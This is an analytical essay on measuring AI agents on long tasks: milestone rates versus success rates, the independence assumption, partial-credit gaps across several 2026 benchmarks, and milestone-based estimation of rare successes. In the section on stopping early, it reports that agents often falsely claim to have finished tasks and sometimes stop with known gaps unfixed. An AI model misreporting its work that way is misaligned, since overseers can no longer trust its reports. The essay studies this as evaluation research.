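Even a rough conversion between the milestone rate and the success rate requires knowing how the milestones depend on each other. A success rate of 4.2% corresponds to a milestone rate of 28.7% if the milestones are ordered and 90% if they are independent. A milestone rate of about 50% implies a success rate of 21.5% if the milestones are ordered and less than one in a billion if they are independent.

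S also grows much faster than M as the pass rate rises. When the pass rate goes from 90% to 95%, S becomes five times as large in both models, while M rises by a factor of 1.7 in the ordered model and barely changes in the independent one. S is the pass rate raised to the 30th power, so a 1% relative improvement in the pass rate, from 90% to 90.9%, raises S by 35%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) expresses the same relationship in terms of task length. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects an error, then the length H at which it succeeds with probability s follows from p^H = s:

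H = ln s / ln p

An agent that passes each step 90% of the time succeeds on half of tasks that are about 7 steps long. At 95% that length is about 14 steps, and at 99% it is 69. Small gains therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish when the rate is already high, which is a reason not to dismiss a rise of a point or two in the milestone rate.

These formulas suit milestones better than single actions, because an agent can make a mistake and correct it before the next milestone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls the power formula "only a baseline" partly for this reason, and illustrates it with made-up rates. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about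 60% survive.

The assumption of a constant q is also unrealistic, since some milestones are harder than others. For ordered milestones the general formula is S = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K, where each q is the pass rate among runs that reached the previous milestone. This formula doesn't require independence. But M depends on where the hard milestones come. If nine of ten ordered milestones are certain and the other has a pass rate of 10%, the success rate is 10% wherever the hard one is placed, but M is 10% if it comes first and 91% if it comes last.

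The average progress of failed runs can help show whether q is constant within a task. If it is, failures are at least as likely at early milestones as at late ones, so failed runs complete less than half of the milestones on average. This holds for any value of q, even if q differs between tasks. If failed runs on a strictly ordered benchmark average 70%, the later milestones must be harder than the earlier ones, and the agent's progress so far is a poor guide to how it will do on the rest.

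### Testing independence against real results

The independent model is popular because it needs only M and K. Yuan and colleagues' tasks are a good test of it because each has about 27 checkpoints, which agents can reach in any order. The best agent they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, had a milestone rate of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, its success rate would have been 0.548 to the 27th power, or about 0.00001%. It actually finished 20.6% of the tasks, about two million times the predicted rate.

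Differences in the number of checkpoints can't explain this. Even if every task had only five checkpoints, the model would give a success rate of 5%. A rate of 20.6% would require between two and three independent checkpoints per task. Most of the 27 checkpoints therefore add little separate information about whether a run will succeed.

A second benchmark gives a similar result, although its designers assume independence. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the similarly named *SaaSBench* of Ren and colleagues), agents operated business applications through a web browser. The best agent earned 43.9% of the credit and completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). Shi and colleagues explain the gap with the formula p^N and call near-zero success "a mathematical inevitability" for tasks with 10 to 20 checkpoints. Tasks with many requirements are hard to finish, but the agent completed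 far more of them than the formula implies. With ten checkpoints the formula gives a success rate of 0.03%, and with twenty it gives far less, so the expected number of successes under independence was at most 0.03.

Independence fails for two reasons, and both make success more common than the formula suggests. One is that tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has 30 milestones, an agent that passes all of them on half of the tasks and 10% of them on the other half has a milestone rate of 55% and a success rate of 50%. Another agent that passes 55% of the milestones on every task has the same milestone rate but will almost never finish a task. The formula averages M over all tasks before raising it to a power, so it predicts almost no successes for either agent.

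Some tasks are harder for agents than others. In *SaaS-Bench*, average scores fall from 65% on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27% on those with at least 18. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The other reason is that milestones within a run succeed or fail together. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to add a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in accounting software. It also filled in a contact person's name, so the software created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record. The customer check was worth 1 point out of 33, but four later checks worth 9 points failed for the same reason.

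There is broader evidence that errors lead to more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that an early coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks produce more failed edits, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the error itself. The paper also describes a more convincing experiment, in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's record of its earlier work made the model less accurate afterwards.

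Such chains of errors make success more common than independence implies. Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They find that success falls faster with task length than the power formula predicts, and they attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. But for fixed pass rates, positive correlation raises the chance of passing every milestone. If an agent passes each of two milestones 80% of the time, it passes both in 64% of runs when they are independent and in 80% when they always succeed or fail together. In the accounting task, the first mistake had already ruled out success, so the errors that followed from it lowered M without changing S.

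Their results are also more mixed than their account suggests. They treat a long task as four times the length of a short one, so a model that finishes 75.8% of short tasks should finish 33.0% (0.758⁴) of long ones. Qwen3 30B finished only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models finished more long tasks than this formula predicts. Mistral Small 3.2 finished 62.6%, compared with a predicted 29.5%. The factor of four is itself a rough guess, so these figures are weak evidence about correlation in either direction.

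M and S can't show which of the two reasons matters more. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 would fit an agent that passes each milestone independently, with a probability of 99% on about a quarter of the tasks and 38% on the rest. They would fit equally well if all the tasks were equally difficult and a fifth of runs happened to go perfectly while the others went wrong early. Repeated runs can distinguish the two, because successes would recur on the same tasks in the first case and vary from task to task in the second. A user who knows which quarter of tasks an agent can handle can rely on it for those, but an agent that fails unpredictably needs checking every time.

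### Untested milestones

When milestones are ordered, an agent that stops at the fourth never attempts the fifth, so the run provides no evidence about whether it could complete the fifth. A milestone completion rate still counts the fifth as missed. In long tasks, most of the missed milestones can be ones the agent never attempted.

In the five-run example, the agent passed 26 milestones and failed 5, one in each run. It never attempted the other 19. Its milestone rate is 52%, but it passed 26 of the 31 milestones it attempted, or 84%. For strictly ordered milestones, this second figure follows from the published averages:

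pass rate on attempted milestones = M / (M + (1 − S)/K)

The term (1 − S)/K is the share of all milestones that the agent failed, since each failed run fails exactly one. In the ordered model with q = 90%, the agent reaches 28.7% of the milestones, fails 3.2% and leaves 68.1% untested, and the formula returns 90%. Reading 28.7% as the agent's reliability on a typical milestone would understate it by a factor of about three. The formula counts a run that ran out of time as having failed its next milestone, which is a little harsh.

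Milestone completion can change the diagnosis of a low success rate. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer security task to test whether an agent can remember something. The agent has to find a generated value, take 2 to 20 further actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs it never found the value, so memory played no part in those failures. It succeeded in 5 of the 6 runs in which it did find the value. In a larger study of the same task, agents succeeded in 205 of the 210 runs in which they found the value.

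Shao and colleagues have evidence, at least for their task, that runs which would normally stop early succeed about as often as other runs once they get further. The pass rate among runs that get further therefore doesn't seem to overstate the agent's ability by selecting the better runs. They gave some runs a hint about which network services used which protocol, and gave matching runs a message of the same length with no useful content. The hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, so it brought in many runs that would otherwise have stopped early. Of the runs that found the value, 86 of 88 succeeded with the hint and 56 of 57 succeeded with the empty message. The result didn't carry over to a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, where the hint had the opposite effect and finding the value no longer reliably led to success.

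Milestones can go untested even when the scoring accepts them in any order. In *SaaS-Bench*, checks failed most often because the required record or file didn't exist, and Shi and colleagues conclude that agents often never attempted the operation. A program that inspects only the final state can't distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that never attempted the step. Yuan and colleagues therefore also examined what the agents did. For each type of difficulty in a task, they labelled the run "Handled", "Blocked" or "Untested". The "Untested" runs included those that failed earlier for an unrelated reason.

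Untested milestones can also make an agent appear to get worse as it works. In the ordered model, an agent whose reliability never changes still passes later milestones less often. At q = 90%, it passes the first milestone in 90% of runs, the tenth in 35% and the thirtieth in 4%. Shi and colleagues found that pass rates fell from early to late checkpoints for every AI model they examined, and concluded that agents become less reliable as a task goes on, but falling pass rates alone don't show this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured the accuracy of individual steps instead, and found that it fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. That is better evidence of a real decline, but the average includes steps taken after an error, and agents rarely recovered from errors. To find out whether later milestones are harder for an agent that has done everything right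 so far, researchers need each milestone's pass rate among only the runs that passed the previous one.

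## How large is the gap between partial progress and finished tasks?

On most long-task benchmarks published in 2026, the best agent earned about 40% to 70% of the partial credit and finished from none to about half of the tasks. The gap varies partly because benchmarks measure progress differently. An agent may earn a point for one correct entry in an expense claim, one passing software test, or an entire subtask with many requirements.

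### Desktop and command-line tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 desktop computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file a travel expense claim by following a written guide, finding the right amounts among receipts and bank records, and recovering employee details from an old report. It must also take account of an email that arrives while it is working. Partial progress is the share of credit the agent earns from checks on the final state.

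| Model | Partial credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% |

The four strongest agents earned between 41% and 55% of the partial credit, but their completion rates ranged from 8% to 21%. Opus 4.8 finished about two and a half times as many tasks as Sonnet 4.6, though it earned only a third more credit. Partial credit clearly separates the strong agents from the weak ones here, but it is a poor guide to which of the strong agents will finish tasks.

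GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both earned just under half of the credit, but GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Opus 4.7 must therefore have got further, on average, on the tasks where it made any progress.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra computation mostly raises partial credit, not completion. They cite GPT-5.5, which earned 49.5% partial credit while writing about 37,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and Opus 4.8, which used six times as many tokens and scored about five points higher. But Opus 4.8 also completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. That is a much larger proportional difference, so the figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. Because the comparison is between two companies' models, it also can't show how more tokens would affect either one. When a single model was tested with different step limits, GPT-5.5 completed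 about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

A change in how the agent operates the computer may have had a larger effect. The table's figures for Opus 4.7 come from runs in which it could issue several actions per step. When it could issue only one, it completed 13.9% of tasks instead of 18.2%, but its partial credit was still 49%. The difference is only about five tasks, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who tracked only partial credit would have missed it.

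Results on Li and colleagues' command-line tasks show a similar gap across more models. They measured partial progress as the weighted average of a task's subtask scores and limited each run to 90 minutes. Of the 782 runs (17 models on 46 tasks), 50 (6.4%) reached the pass threshold of 0.95, including the 3.2% of runs that earned full credit. Another 62.8% scored between 0.05 and 0.95, and the remaining 30.8% scored below 0.05.

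The typical unfinished run on this benchmark had a good deal left to do. Of the 491 runs that scored between 0.05 and 0.95, about four in five earned less than three quarters of the credit. Li and colleagues stress that many runs fail only at the last few steps or checks, which describes the 90 near misses reasonably well. These near misses outnumbered the 50 passes.

Li and colleagues also found that pass rate and average credit ranked the models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). They take this to mean that the two scores measure different aspects of performance, but much of the disagreement could be noise. Fourteen of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer, so one lucky run could move a model above several others.

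Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) found another reversal in model rankings in *ClawForge*, using more tasks. They tested seven models on 362 short office workflows, such as repairing a half-finished project plan, with a limit of 25 steps. GPT-5.3-Codex earned the most partial credit (82%) but ranked fourth on finished tasks (40.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks (45.3%) and earned 79% partial credit. For both models, partial credit exceeded completion by more than 30 percentage points, so a wide gap doesn't require hundreds of steps.

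### Everyday projects and software products

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) counts progress in much larger units than the single checks of *OSWORLD 2.0*. Its 32 everyday projects take place in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and each can take an agent thousands of steps. Each project has an average of 195 criteria, but the main partial score counts only subtasks that the agent fully completes. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal set-up. The figure rose to 38.5% with a ready-made harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. No model completed a whole project with either set-up.

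A score of 38.5% on fully completed subtasks may well represent more usable work than a higher score on small, separate checks. The completed subtasks each met all their requirements, so a person taking over the project could perhaps keep some of them. That depends on how the subtasks fit together, and Chua designed later stages to use decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones.

Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks separately, with the same scoring criteria, and the agents did substantially better than inside a complete project. This was meant to isolate the effect of a long run, but an agent inside a project may also be working from a wrong figure that it calculated several stages earlier. The comparison does show that testing subtasks separately would overestimate how many an agent completes in a real project.

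In some cases the gap is a single defect, a far smaller problem for a developer than the missing half of an *OSWORLD 2.0* task. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models on building 17 web products through successive feature requests. A browser agent then checked the finished products against 544 test plans, and a build passed only if it passed every plan for that product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. With an average of 32 plans per product, a 98% pass rate means that builds failed fewer than one plan on average.

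### How the gap changes with the size of the task

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the size of tasks. They generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, by linking small activities so that later ones needed the results of earlier ones. A scripted solution completed every task, so each was possible. They measured a task's size by the amount of text that passed between this solution and its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 tokens to a million.

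*SkillHorizon* measures partial progress as the share of local business goals that are met when the agent stops. A task counts as finished only if it also satisfies the requirements that connect those goals. Five models attempted every task once, and the table gives their averages. The last column uses the formula for the average progress of failed runs, assuming a finished task has met all its local goals.

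| Task size (tokens) | Local goals met | Tasks finished | Average progress of unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 90% | 76% | 61% |
| 128,000 | 80% | 56% | 55% |
| 256,000 | 71% | 44% | 49% |
| 512,000 | 58% | 34% | 36% |
| 1 million | 47% | 22% | 31% |

The difference between goals met and tasks finished grows from 15 points to 24 as the task doubles from the smallest size, and then changes little. Even so, agents seem to fail differently on medium and large tasks. As tasks grow, unfinished runs stop much earlier, after meeting about a third of the goals on the largest tasks compared with three fifths on the smallest (last column).

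The average progress of unfinished runs fell by about half on larger tasks, even though the lower success rate should have raised it. Some runs that would have finished a smaller task fail late on a larger one, so they count as unfinished runs with high progress.

A model that finishes no tasks may have done most of the work or almost none of it. On finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of goals at the smallest size and 85.8% at the largest, but the share of tasks it finished fell from 66.7% to zero. On field maintenance tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from meeting 98.6% of goals to 4.6%, and from finishing 96.7% of tasks to none. Each figure is based on 30 tasks.

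High partial progress was also a less reliable sign of success on larger tasks. Among runs that met at least 90% of their local goals, 95.3% finished the task at the smallest size and 71.6% at the largest. Part of this decline may be because a larger task has more goals left when 90% are done, such as five out of fifty compared with one out of ten.

Grok 4.6 still finished 52.4% of the million-token tasks and met 73.4% of their goals. Liu and colleagues increased the amount of work and the number of connections between activities at the same time, so their results can't show how much of the decline comes from length and how much from coordination.

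Completion also fell with task length in *OSWORLD 2.0*. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Partial progress evidently fell on most long tasks as well. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% had a partial score below 0.3 when averaged across five models, though the strongest may have done better. That result casts doubt on Yuan and colleagues' claim that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks while completion collapses.

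Task length doesn't explain all the difficulty. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% had an average partial score below 0.3. Some of these require actions people find easy, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen. An agent that works from occasional screenshots misses the pop-up because it clicks where the pop-up used to be.

### Newer models and longer runs

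By October 2026, Li and colleagues had enlarged their command-line benchmark to 77 tasks, corrected faults in the original, and doubled the time limit to three hours. Of 1,145 runs by 15 models, 192 (16.8%) passed at the 0.95 threshold, compared with 6.4% in the first version. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 37 tasks (48.1%) and earned 69% of the available credit.

The improvement came mainly on new tasks. Thirty of the added tasks ask the agent to write a program that behaves like existing scientific or engineering software, given examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of them. On the other 47 tasks, 46 of them from the first version, it passed 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14. The best model on the first version, Grok 4.5, had passed 13 of 46. The highest score on the older tasks had therefore barely changed, although the corrections may have made some tasks harder or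 easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 7 passes in the first version to 14 in the new one. Extra time is a plausible reason, since 42% of all successes in the new version came after the first hour. But agents in the new version also benefited from repaired tasks and a harness that resumes the run when an agent wrongly claims to have finished. The two results don't show how much each change contributed.

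The gap between the two kinds of score is especially wide on the thirty new tasks. The average score across all models is 0.221 with yes-or-no scoring and 0.653 on a six-stage partial-credit scale. Elsewhere in the benchmark, agents made little progress on nine tasks, with no model scoring above 0.2. Eight of these require the agent to find and repair faults in an existing analysis. Li and colleagues conclude that the hardest tasks require sustained debugging and that agents are missing more than a final step.

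Completion can rise quickly once agents come close to finishing. Catasta reports that over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products rose from 3% to 53% on the public part of *ViBench 2.0*, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

### Lost requirements

Most explanations for unfinished runs come from researchers reading records of what agents did. These records can show where a run went wrong, but they are weaker evidence that the agent would have finished without that fault, because a run may contain several faults, each enough to prevent success.

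After examining such records, Yuan and colleagues concluded that agents could generally operate programs and write code but lost track of the task as a whole. In one purchasing task, a chat message replaces an earlier rule while the agent is busy with a request, and another message then changes the limits on budget and suppliers. Agents kept working from the out-of-date information. They also lost details they had found themselves. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of steps but got the exact daily allowances and attachments wrong in the claim it submitted.

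Chen (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, found related failures in 65 office tasks that each required the agent to follow a company procedure of 20 to 124 pages. The best of thirty model configurations met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Agents lost the details of rules during long runs, or followed a plausible request from someone in the simulated company instead of the written procedure. Some carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Forgetting can't fully explain that last failure, because the agent had just seen the relevant fact.

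In one experiment, giving agents the correct requirements only slightly increased how often they finished, which suggests that missing requirements were not the main obstacle. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) tested six combinations of model and harness on taking over existing software projects, where the agent has to work out the current requirements from a long history of requests. Agents fully delivered the requested change in 4.95% of cases, and in 8.11% when they received a correct statement of the requirements. Even with that help, most of their success was in keeping software that others had written working. The project could still be built in 96.40% of cases and its existing functions still worked in 90.99%, but the tests of the change itself passed in only 9.01%.

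The experiment makes it unlikely that unclear or incomplete instructions account for most of the unfinished tasks in that study. It doesn't rule out forgetting as a cause, because an agent can receive a complete list of requirements at the start and fail to apply one of them two hours later.

### Missing checks

Agents often fail to check their work, or check the wrong thing. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, less than 7% of their activity was error recovery and repair. Yuan and colleagues expect large gains if agents do more of this. The figure alone doesn't establish that, because an agent that made no mistakes would spend nothing on repairs, but these agents clearly made mistakes.

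One difficulty is that the available tests may not cover what matters. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build repeatedly on their own earlier work, describes an agent that wrote software for laying out web pages. The software passed every public test, but only two of those tests concerned "floats", elements that text flows around. The hidden tests included 22 on floats, which the software sized incorrectly. Having the agent write more tests might not have helped, because an agent that has misread the specification will write tests that confirm its misreading.

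Work can also be correct on its own but unusable at the next stage. In the social media tasks of Liu and colleagues, agents ran supplied scripts successfully and submitted exactly what the scripts produced, but the receiving system sometimes rejected it. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. Most rejected submissions broke a rule about which earlier sources they could use or how much a particular audience was already receiving. Checking that the script had run without an error would have missed both problems.

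Lai and colleagues found that agents also leave repairs half done. In one kind of task, the agent must remove an outdated item from a workflow and create the correct replacement. No model succeeded in more than about 17% of these tasks. Many models found the outdated item and tried to replace it but did not complete both steps, which left the workflow inconsistent.

### Stopping early and running out of time

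Benchmark results conflict on whether agents stop too soon or need more time. Li and colleagues report that 79% of unresolved runs in their first version ended because the 90 minutes ran out, and 19% because the agent stopped by itself. Their breakdown covers 660 runs, although 782 runs with 50 passes should leave 732 unresolved. Depending on how the other 72 ended, the share that ran out of time could be from 71% to 81%, which is a large majority in either case.

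Most of the runs that timed out were far from finished. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Fourteen of the runs that stopped early scored at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues interpret these as cases where the agent wrongly judged that it had finished. Seven of the fourteen came from different models working on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. The cause may be a fault common to many models or something peculiar to that task.

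In *SkillHorizon*, by contrast, giving up early became common as tasks grew. Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of these runs ended with less than a quarter of the local goals met and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused. On the largest tasks, 54.0% did. These percentages aren't shares of all failures, because they exclude runs that ended in other ways.

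The two results are compatible because the limits differ. Li and colleagues gave every task the same 90 minutes, and agents used an average of 88.9. Liu and colleagues based each task's limit on the number of calls their scripted solution needed, plus a margin, so larger tasks had higher limits. A benchmark with a tight limit will record many timeouts, but the same agents might stop early under a looser one.

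Agents' reports are a poor guide to whether they have finished. In the second version of their benchmark, Li and colleagues found that 92% of claims to have completed a task came from runs that never passed. Repeated claims inflate this figure, because a successful run needs only one accepted claim, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 claims on each task it failed to solve. Still, its first claim typically came after only seven minutes.

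Some agents stop after identifying unfinished work. In *Multi-step SWE*, two Claude models acknowledged gaps in their final reports on 68% and 52% of the steps they failed, while no other model did so on more than 37%. Both Claude models stopped with time left. Better self-checking alone would not have changed the outcome of the steps with acknowledged gaps, because the agent had already found a shortcoming and did not fix it.

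Extra tool calls seem to help agents finish tasks after an error, even where they add little partial credit. Liu and colleagues examined runs that had hit an error within the number of tool calls the scripted solution needed, and compared their results at that point with their results after the extra allowance. On the largest tasks, the share finished rose from 5.3% to 27.4%, but the share of local goals met only from 51.2% to 56.9%. On the smallest tasks, the share finished rose from 13.6% to 70.8%.

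An even larger time allowance might not help agents. In *Multi-step SWE*, few failures came from running out of time, and a model's successful and failed sessions on the same step lasted about equally long. Failing agents seldom used all the time they had, so those runs can't show what more time would have achieved.

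## Can milestones estimate a success rate too small to observe?

For ordered milestones, the success rate is the product of the conditional pass rates, which suggests a way to estimate it even when no run finishes the task. An agent that passes each of four milestones one time in ten should finish about one run in 10,000, and a hundred attempts at each milestone are enough to estimate each rate roughly. But the product can be badly wrong if attempts at later milestones start from unrealistic states, or if the agent could finish the task without passing every milestone.

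### What zero successes show

A handful of failed runs rules out very little. If an agent's true success rate is p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

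| Failed runs, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The five failed runs in the earlier example are therefore compatible with an agent that finishes almost half the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed runs, or 3,000 hours of agent time for a single task if each run lasts an hour.

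Small samples can also make an unchanged agent look as if it has improved. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. A task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Modified versions of the agent later solved seven of the 83 tasks at least once, but the paper does not attribute this to the modifications, because the original agent might well have done the same with more runs.

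If the failed runs come from different tasks, the limit applies to the average success rate over those tasks. Kimi K2.6 ran once on each of 46 command-line tasks and passed none at the 95% bar, so its average success rate on them could be as high as 6%. Its success rate on any one of the tasks could be far higher, since a single failure rules out only rates close to 100%.

### Measuring each milestone separately

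Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, where even a small chance of success may matter. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe a simplified version of it:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order, ending with the finished task.
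2. Run the agent from the beginning many times, stopping each run when it passes or fails the first milestone. The share that pass is q₁.
3. Start new runs from a state in which the first milestone is already complete, and measure the share that pass the second, q₂.
4. Do the same for each remaining milestone, then multiply:

estimated success rate = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K

The new runs in step 3 are essential. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for agents that find their way out of one building and into another, points out that conditional pass rates from a single set of full runs multiply back to exactly the success rate observed in those runs. In the five-run example, one run reached the ninth milestone and none reached the tenth, so the last pass rate is 0 out of 1 and the product is zero. Conditional pass rates from the same runs therefore add no information about success, but they can still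 help with diagnosis. *FeatureArc* (2026), for example, reports how often coding agents complete a stage of a project after passing all the earlier ones.

Højmark and colleagues illustrate the benefit of new runs with a task that has two milestones, each with a pass rate of 5%. The true success rate is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In 100 full runs, only about five reach the second milestone, so nearly all the effort goes into measuring the first. There is a 78% chance that none of the 100 runs succeeds, and a single success would give an estimate of 1%, four times the true rate. With 100 runs at each milestone, the variance of the estimate is about 9.5 times lower, which reduces the standard error from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. The estimate is still rough, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

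The comparison assumes that the two approaches take the same amount of work, because each milestone is only part of the task. That is reasonable if a failing agent continues to the end of a full run. If researchers stopped each full run at the first failure, 100 runs would need only about 105 milestone attempts, compared with 200 for the milestone method. For the same number of attempts, the milestone method would then reduce variance about fivefold.

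Højmark and colleagues also prove that splitting the task into milestones never increases the variance of the estimated success rate, provided each milestone is sampled as many times as the full task would be run. The proof assumes that the milestones are necessary for success, that their pass rates multiply to the true success rate, and that the samples are independent.

The product of pass rates estimates the probability of success, whereas the milestone completion rate, M, doesn't estimate the probability of anything in particular. In the two-milestone example, 5% of full runs reach the first milestone and 0.25% reach the second, so M is the average of the two, about 2.6%. That is about ten times the success rate, and more runs would not remove the difference. Splitting one milestone into two also usually changes M but not the product, because the pass rates of the two new milestones multiply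 to give the old one.

### Where the later runs start

To test the second milestone, researchers need a state in which the first is complete. They can write a solution to the earlier part themselves, as Phuong and colleagues did, or let the agent continue from one of its own runs, chosen at random from those that passed the first milestone, as Højmark and colleagues did.

A human solution can bias the estimate in either direction. It is often cleaner than the agent's work and so easier to build on, but it may take an approach that the agent would not have chosen and handles badly. The agent's own runs are closer to what happens in a full attempt, but they may be few or atypical.

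In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the estimated success rate depended heavily on the work the agent was given at the start of the second milestone. The agent had to modify a short program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work. The estimate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those seven runs and 4.3% when it started from a human solution. Both calculations used the same pass rate for the first milestone, so the second milestone's pass rate must have risen from one or two per cent to about 60%.

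One of 100 full runs of that task succeeded. This doesn't settle which estimate was better, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, and one with a true rate of 4.3% has about a 7% chance of succeeding at most once. The variance formula also overstates the estimate's precision here, because a hundred runs that all start from the same seven states carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

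Later work suggests that clean starting states can inflate pass rates considerably. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents added a series of features to existing software. When each feature started from the reference version of the code, leading models scored over 80%. When the agents had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38%. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These scores also penalise breaking existing functions, so they aren't simple pass rates. The agents also kept going after failing a milestone, whereas the milestone method continues only from runs that passed. The drop therefore overstates the method's error, but even a modest error compounds across milestones. If the true pass rate is 60% at each of six milestones and clean starting states raise it to 80%, the estimated success rate is 26% instead of 5%.

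Work that passes a milestone's check can still contain faults. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents coding tasks on which another agent had already submitted a solution that looked complete but failed some hidden tests. On the code repository tasks, the typical inherited solution passed 98.4% of the tests, yet agents' success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower, depending on the model, than when they started the same tasks from nothing. In most of their failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. If a milestone check misses faults like these, an agent in a full run will carry them into the next stage. Runs that start from a correct human solution don't contain these faults, so the success rate estimated from them is too high.

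A clean transcript can have a similar effect to clean files, since errors in a model's record of earlier work can make its later steps less accurate. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that recent "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were largely unaffected by such errors. The bias from clean transcripts may therefore be smaller for current agents, although errors in the files would remain whichever model continued the work.

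Starting states cause little trouble when a program can generate the exact state a full run would reach. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the moves follow a fixed sequence and the correct position before each one is known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated the success rate per step from a random subset of moves and used it to plan a run of a million steps. The error rate also remained stable as the puzzle grew. Few real tasks are like this. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that a product of pass rates guarantees nothing unless each rate holds from every correct state the earlier stages can produce, and that an average over separately prepared inputs doesn't establish this.

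### A comparison with full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that the agents could finish often enough to measure directly. The tasks involved running code, using a command line, and solving logic and maths problems. They had two to eight milestones, each dependent on the one before. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the easier ones. For every task, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the whole task and 100 times on each milestone, starting the later milestones from the agent's own successful work.

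They scored the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone, in order, and then the correct final answer. Under the other rule, a run succeeded if the final answer was correct, regardless of the milestones.

| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, final answer only |
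|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
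| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

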